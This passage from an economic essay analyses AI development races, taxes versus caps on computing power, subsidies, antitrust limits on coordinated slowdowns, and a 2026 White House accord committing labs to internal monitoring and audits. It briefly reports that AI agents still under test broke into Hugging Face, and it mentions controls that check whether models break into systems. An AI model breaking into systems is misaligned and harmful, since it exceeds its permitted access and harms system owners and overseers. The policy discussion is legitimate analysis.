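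Amodei describes a similar reward in recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that commercial competition also causes a race to the bottom. One test of his claim is whether practices that recruits can see spread faster than equally useful ones they can't. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some candidates name a safety practice mainly to show they would fit in. He also objects that by staying at the front, Anthropic encourages rivals to develop faster.

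Legal exposure better explains OpenAI's pauses than Anthropic's latest delay. OpenAI stopped work soon after specific failures, and continuing after a known failure would have made it easier for a court to find recklessness. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also warned investors about lawsuits over harm from its models and may not be able to insure itself adequately. But Amodei says no incident prompted the November delay.

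Anthropic used part of that delay to protect its model weights from theft. Stolen weights would help competitors as well as criminals, so a company would pay for some of this security even if it cared only about profit. The work on the model's alignment is better evidence of concern about wider harm, though customers also prefer models that do what they are told.

Anthropic's filing is weak evidence of how dangerous the company thinks AI is, because companies selling shares have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of. Its list is long even for such a filing, taking up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. But the warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" is more useful, because it concerns Anthropic's own business and directly fits the race models.

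Critics suspect rent-seeking, which means using regulation to gain income at other people's expense. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that if only the largest laboratories can afford to comply with regulation, they will be able to write the rules and shut others out. Amodei's plan is aimed at frontier developers, so it doesn't closely fit the suspicion that a firm wants to burden small competitors. It could still protect today's leaders by making it more expensive for other firms to join them.

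Anthropic has also accepted some burdens before any law required them, and thezvi notes that Amodei opposes broad federal rules that would override state laws. A company seeking only protection would probably prefer a single lenient federal law. But a six-week delay is a small sacrifice for influence over legislation that could shape the industry for years. Rent-seeking is unlikely to explain everything Anthropic has done, but the evidence doesn't show that the company's preferred rules would be best for society.

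Anthropic's legal form makes its conduct harder to interpret. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A company owned by Anthropic's founders would control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. Anthropic may therefore slow down because its leaders care about outsiders, and a rival with different owners might not. A model of profit-seeking firms could still describe that rival accurately.

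Some critics think both the unilateral and the proposed delays are much too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes for the AI Futures Project that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. If he is right, firms could solve their coordination problem and still leave the public exposed to most of the danger. Firms' behavior can't settle whether the delays are long enough, because it shows how much firms are willing to give up but not how much the public would lose in a disaster.

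Better evidence should be available in January 2027, since Anthropic says it will extend the delay if its security and alignment work isn't ready. A longer delay while competitors keep releasing models would be harder to explain as publicity that requires little sacrifice. Developers could make such evidence much more reliable by giving their evaluators each planned training date in advance, along with records of testing time and safety staffing. Researchers could then compare a developer's plans with what it did after a rival's launch.

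## What taxes, subsidies and common rules do

Different market failures need different policies, and each policy can fail in its own way, so evidence that a market has failed doesn't show which policy would correct it.

| Failure | Policy that fits it | How the policy can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | Tax or liability | The government or court misjudges the harm |
| Racing | Common rule on speed | Firms cheat, or foreign rivals ignore it |
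| Safety that buyers cannot see | Audits | Auditors are lenient |
| Too little safety research | Subsidy | It pays for work firms would do anyway |
| Market power | Competition policy | More firms race harder |
| Hasty adoption | Tax on early use, or small trials first | Useful systems arrive late |

### Taxes and caps

A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that an extra unit of an activity does to other people. If each unit of computing power causes $30 of expected harm to others, a developer that pays a $30 tax will use another unit only when it is worth at least $30 more than its pre-tax price. The developer pays before anyone is hurt, so the tax also works on a firm that couldn't afford the damages after a disaster. But the government has to estimate the harm in advance.

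A cap limits the activity directly. If the government knew exactly what firms gain from the activity, a tax and a cap could achieve the same result. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) shows which of the two works better when the government doesn't know this.

Suppose the last of x units of computing power is worth 100 − x to developers, but this value is equally likely to turn out 20 higher or 20 lower. The table compares the best tax and the best cap the government can set before it knows which. Losses are relative to what the government would have chosen with full information.

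| Harm from the last unit | Best cap | Loss under the cap | Best tax | Units used under the tax | Loss under the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steeply (4x) | 20 | 40 | 80 | 0 or 40 | 640 |
| Rises slowly (x/4) | 80 | 160 | 20 | 60 or 100 | 10 |

When harm rises steeply, the tax may let firms use 40 units, the last of which does 160 of harm for a gain of 80. When harm rises slowly, the cap stops firms from using units that would have been worth much more than the harm they did. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of the tax is

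σ² × (c − b) / (2c²),

where σ² is the variance of the firms' gain, c is how fast that gain falls with each unit, and b is how fast the harm rises. Here σ² is 400 and c is 1, so the tax is worse by 600 in the first row and better by 150 in the second.

Ordinary errors by AI models probably grow in proportion to use, which favours a tax. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger can jump when capability passes the safety threshold, which favours a cap at the threshold. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't by itself favour either policy. But a cap does better if activities that turn out unusually profitable also turn out unusually dangerous, which seems likely for the most capable models.

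A tax could also offset the incentive to race. Gan's formulas imply that when three firms keep to the pace they would jointly choose, one of them could still raise its expected payoff by about 2.7 per cent by arriving a month earlier. A tax of that size for each month gained would remove the incentive. For a firm that expects to be worth $1 trillion, the tax would be about $27 billion a month. But if a head start were worth twice as much as the government thought, firms paying this tax would still put about 40 per cent of their computing power into capability research, instead of 0.06 per cent. An enforced cap on research would avoid this problem.

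### Systems of unknown harm

Governments often can't estimate even roughly how much harm a new AI system might do. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles find that under such uncertainty, neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing is enough to reach the social optimum. When tests are cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability comes close, even if developers can't pay for all the harm they might do.

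A hypothetical example shows why the combination helps. A developer can build an ambitious system that earns $100 million or a modest one that earns $90 million. Each has a one-in-ten chance of causing harm, which would total $800 million for the ambitious system and $300 million for the modest one. After subtracting expected harm, the ambitious system is worth $20 million to society and the modest one $60 million. A regulator that approves anything with a positive value would approve both, and the developer would build the ambitious one.

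Liability alone doesn't change this choice if the developer has only $200 million to lose, because it expects to pay $20 million in damages whichever system it builds. If it must first test the system on a tenth of its users, and withdraw it if it does harm, the harm is at most $80 million, which the developer can pay. Ignoring the cost of the test, the ambitious system is then worth $82 million to both the developer and society, and the modest one $78 million. The developer still builds the ambitious system, which is now also the better choice for society.

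The combination fails if a small test can't reveal the harm, or if the test itself could cause a disaster. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

### When one failure offsets another

A tax that corrects one failure can make another worse. Suppose the price of an AI service is 100 − Q when firms sell Q units. Each unit costs 20 to produce and does 30 of harm to outsiders, so the social optimum is 50 units, where the price equals the full cost of 50. The table shows outcomes with and without a tax of 30 per unit, assuming each firm decides how much to sell while taking its rivals' sales as given.

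| Sellers | Units without tax | Loss to society | Units with tax | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect competition | 80 | 450 | 50 | 0 |
| Five firms | 66.7 | 139 | 41.7 | 35 |
| Two firms | 53.3 | 6 | 33.3 | 139 |
| Monopoly | 40 | 50 | 25 | 312.5 |

Competitive firms sell 30 units too many because they ignore the harm. A monopolist restricts sales to raise its price, and so sells 10 units too few even after counting the harm. The tax corrects the competitive market but makes the monopolist cut its sales from 40 to 25. Breaking up the monopoly without taxing the harm would also make things worse, raising the loss from 50 to 450.

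With n equal firms, the right tax per unit is 30 − 50/n, which is 20 for five firms and 5 for two. For a monopolist it is −20, so the government should subsidise each unit by 20 even though each unit does 30 of harm.

The five-firm case may be closest to the current market. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes a White House official, Ryan Baasch, who counted "at least five frontier AI labs" and saw no problem with concentration. Du also measured a concentration of sales roughly equal to that of a market with five firms of equal size.

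A cap of 50 units is more robust than the tax, because it is exactly right in the first three rows and has no effect on the monopolist. But under perfect competition, the cap raises the price from 20 to 50 and gives the firms a profit of 1,500, which the government would collect under the tax. Firms therefore have a reason to prefer a cap even if they don't care about the harm.

### The price of computing power

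Computing power is an obvious thing to tax or subsidise, because frontier developers use so much of it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model firms that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance makes a firm more likely to win the race. A firm's odds of not causing a disaster are

A × (computing power for safety)^α × (performance)^(−θ),

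and its performance is B × (computing power for performance)^β. A and B measure how productive the firm is at each kind of work. α and β measure how much each benefits from more computing power, and θ measures how much harder better performance makes safety.

If a firm doubles both kinds of computing power, its odds of safety are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the firm starts with a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Doubling raises that chance to 13.6 per cent if θ is 2, but lowers it to 8.5 per cent if θ is 0.5. When firms are identical, raising the price of computing power, as a tax does, makes them safer if θ is greater than α/β and more dangerous if θ is smaller.

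If the government taxed only the computing power used for performance, a developer could try to avoid the tax by claiming that a training run was safety research, since the same chips are used for both. Jensen and colleagues also note that researchers know much less about how safety improves with computing power than about how performance does.

They find that a large enough subsidy to one firm can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because rivals give up competing and the subsidised firm can spend its cheap computing power on safety. This result depends on the firm caring only about winning. If it also wanted better performance for its own sake, it would keep improving its capabilities. The subsidy also makes the firm dominant, so it could charge too much.

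Modest subsidies can make a disaster more likely. The firm that receives one is still in a race and may spend much of the money on performance, while its rival cuts safety to keep up. In one example, one firm is twice as productive at improving performance, and a subsidy halves the price of computing power. If higher performance makes safety moderately harder, it is best to subsidise the more productive firm, because a bigger lead relieves the pressure on it. If higher performance makes safety much harder, it is best to subsidise nobody.

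Subsidising the more careful firm can also backfire. The subsidy usually helps if the other firm thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. But if the firms differ in how much they fear a disaster, subsidising the less fearful one is often better, because the fearful firm won't cut safety much to keep up and the less fearful firm can put more into safety once it has a lead. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by solving their model for many sets of values but did not prove them, and each firm in the model chooses only once.

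Subsidies for specific safety research avoid some of these problems. In the earlier example, the method cost $30 million to develop and was worth $12 million to each developer, so a grant of just over $18 million would persuade one developer to do the work. But firms may race faster if the method makes racing less dangerous.

### What a speed limit has to measure

A common rule on speed needs something that inspectors can measure. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists three things that Amodei suggested limiting: the computing power used in training, the nature of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. It adds that developers could agree on capability checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into computer systems at a certain success rate would have to pass alignment tests before its developer continued.

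Computing power is the easiest of these to count. But algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, so a fixed limit would allow the equivalent of three times as much computing after one year and nine times as much after two. The use of AI in research would drive any acceleration more directly, but it happens inside companies, where outsiders can't see it. Checkpoints relate most directly to danger, but they give developers a reason to make their models score just below the threshold.

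Penalties have to be large to deter cheating. If a month's head start is worth 2.7 per cent of a firm's value and inspectors catch one cheat in four, the penalty must exceed 10.7 per cent of that value for each month gained. For a $1 trillion company, this is more than $100 billion. Faster detection would lower the penalty needed, because the firm would gain less before it had to stop.

Foreign rivals limit how long a national rule can last. If American firms stopped completely and Chinese firms continued at the same pace, the average American lead would be gone in seven months. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year, which is plausible if followers slow down when they have no leader to copy. Jensen and colleagues point out that governments themselves may regulate too little in order to beat other countries.

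Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, the two countries might slow down without a world government forcing them to. They would still need a way to inspect each other's data centres. Amodei considers global coordination the hardest step in his plan.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American competition law may prevent developers from agreeing among themselves to limit the pace of development. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts automatically condemn competitors' agreements whose only purpose is to restrict output, and are unlikely to accept safety as a justification. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts weigh its benefits against its harm to competition. Courts could automatically condemn an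 agreement to slow down together. Developers would face much less legal risk if they did safety research jointly but each set its own timetable.

The automatic rule makes sense when output does no harm to outsiders. In the example with a production cost of 20, a cartel would sell 40 units, as a monopolist would. With no harm to outsiders, society would lose 800 under the cartel and nothing under competition. With harm of 30 a unit, society would lose only 50 under the cartel and 450 under competition. The cartel does better than competition whenever the harm exceeds 20 a unit, though a public cap or tax would do better still.

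Lawyers disagree about how much cooperation the law already allows. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, a French news report, cites David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division. He argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, and that the law protects restrictions necessary to a legitimate collaboration. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers have argued their case badly and should have emphasised joint safety procedures, treating slower releases as a side effect.

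Current and former antitrust officials are mostly sceptical that developers need an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the antitrust division, says in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. A 2014 government statement supports this for sharing technical information about cyber threats, but it doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. In December 2024, the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* noted that the agencies had consulted on a replacement but not issued one.

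Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. Four subscribers to AI services have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that an agreement to slow development reduces the value of their subscriptions (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). The subscribers accept that AI should slow down for safety, but object to private companies arranging it among themselves.

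Competitors can also agree to be less safe. Clubic describes how European carmakers worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI developers that set a shared safety standard could likewise treat it as a maximum. Congress could avoid much of the antitrust problem by setting the standard itself, because firms that obey a statute don't need an agreement with one another.

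### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four commitments for each company:

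- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they break into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that oversees the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or specify a single method of testing.

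Gan argues that the Accord leaves the race unchanged, because each firm still gains as much by arriving early. Audits might lead firms to do more safety research, but this would achieve much less than a speed limit. In his model, if every firm raised safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, racing firms would raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same safety research and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 per cent.

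The audits might do more if they let firms see their rivals' progress. But the Accord doesn't require auditors to publish anything, so this would depend on what the companies agreed at their meetings. Internal records of known faults could also make liability more effective, because a developer that ignored its own auditor would find it harder to defend itself in court.

The companies and the government have since agreed on dates for the next steps. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports on their 3 December meeting, where SpaceX appeared in place of xAI. By 31 December, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will put the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim for a board committee to meet and review compliance.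 These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but none of the steps limits how fast the companies develop AI.

### Protection for incumbents

Critics think stronger rules would mainly help the companies asking for them. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, says in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption are asking for barriers "that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objects to a few companies writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, calls the request a pretext for a cartel.

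George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. AI regulators would be especially vulnerable to such capture, because the developers know most about the technology and employ many of the experts. As aicentral points out, a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when its competitors can release their models.

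A regulator who badly misjudges the outside harm can still improve on a competitive market, but not on a concentrated one. In the example with outside harm of 30, any tax between 0 and 60 is better than no tax if competition is perfect. The range shrinks to 0 to 40 with five firms and 0 to 10 with two, and any tax on a monopolist makes things worse. This room for error doesn't extend to an irreversible disaster, where a limit that is slightly too loose might do great harm.

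Exempting small developers whose models add little danger would answer part of the critics' case. Governments could also auction permits to use computing power instead of giving them to existing firms. In the example of the 50-unit cap, this would transfer the 1,500 of profit to the public. Firms that supported the cap only for the profit would lose interest, but those that feared a disaster would still support it. Newcomers would buy permits on the same terms as everyone else.

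A limit that exists for safety should loosen as safety research catches up, and a public body should decide when, because the firms would prefer to keep a profitable limit in place. Prices would also help show whether the firms were restricting only research, since a limit on research should leave more computing power for customers. In Gan's model, the common rule raises customers' share of computing power from 45 to about 95 per cent. Competing firms with that much spare capacity would be expected to cut the prices of their existing models. If prices rose while chips stood idle, the firms would probably be restricting sales as well.
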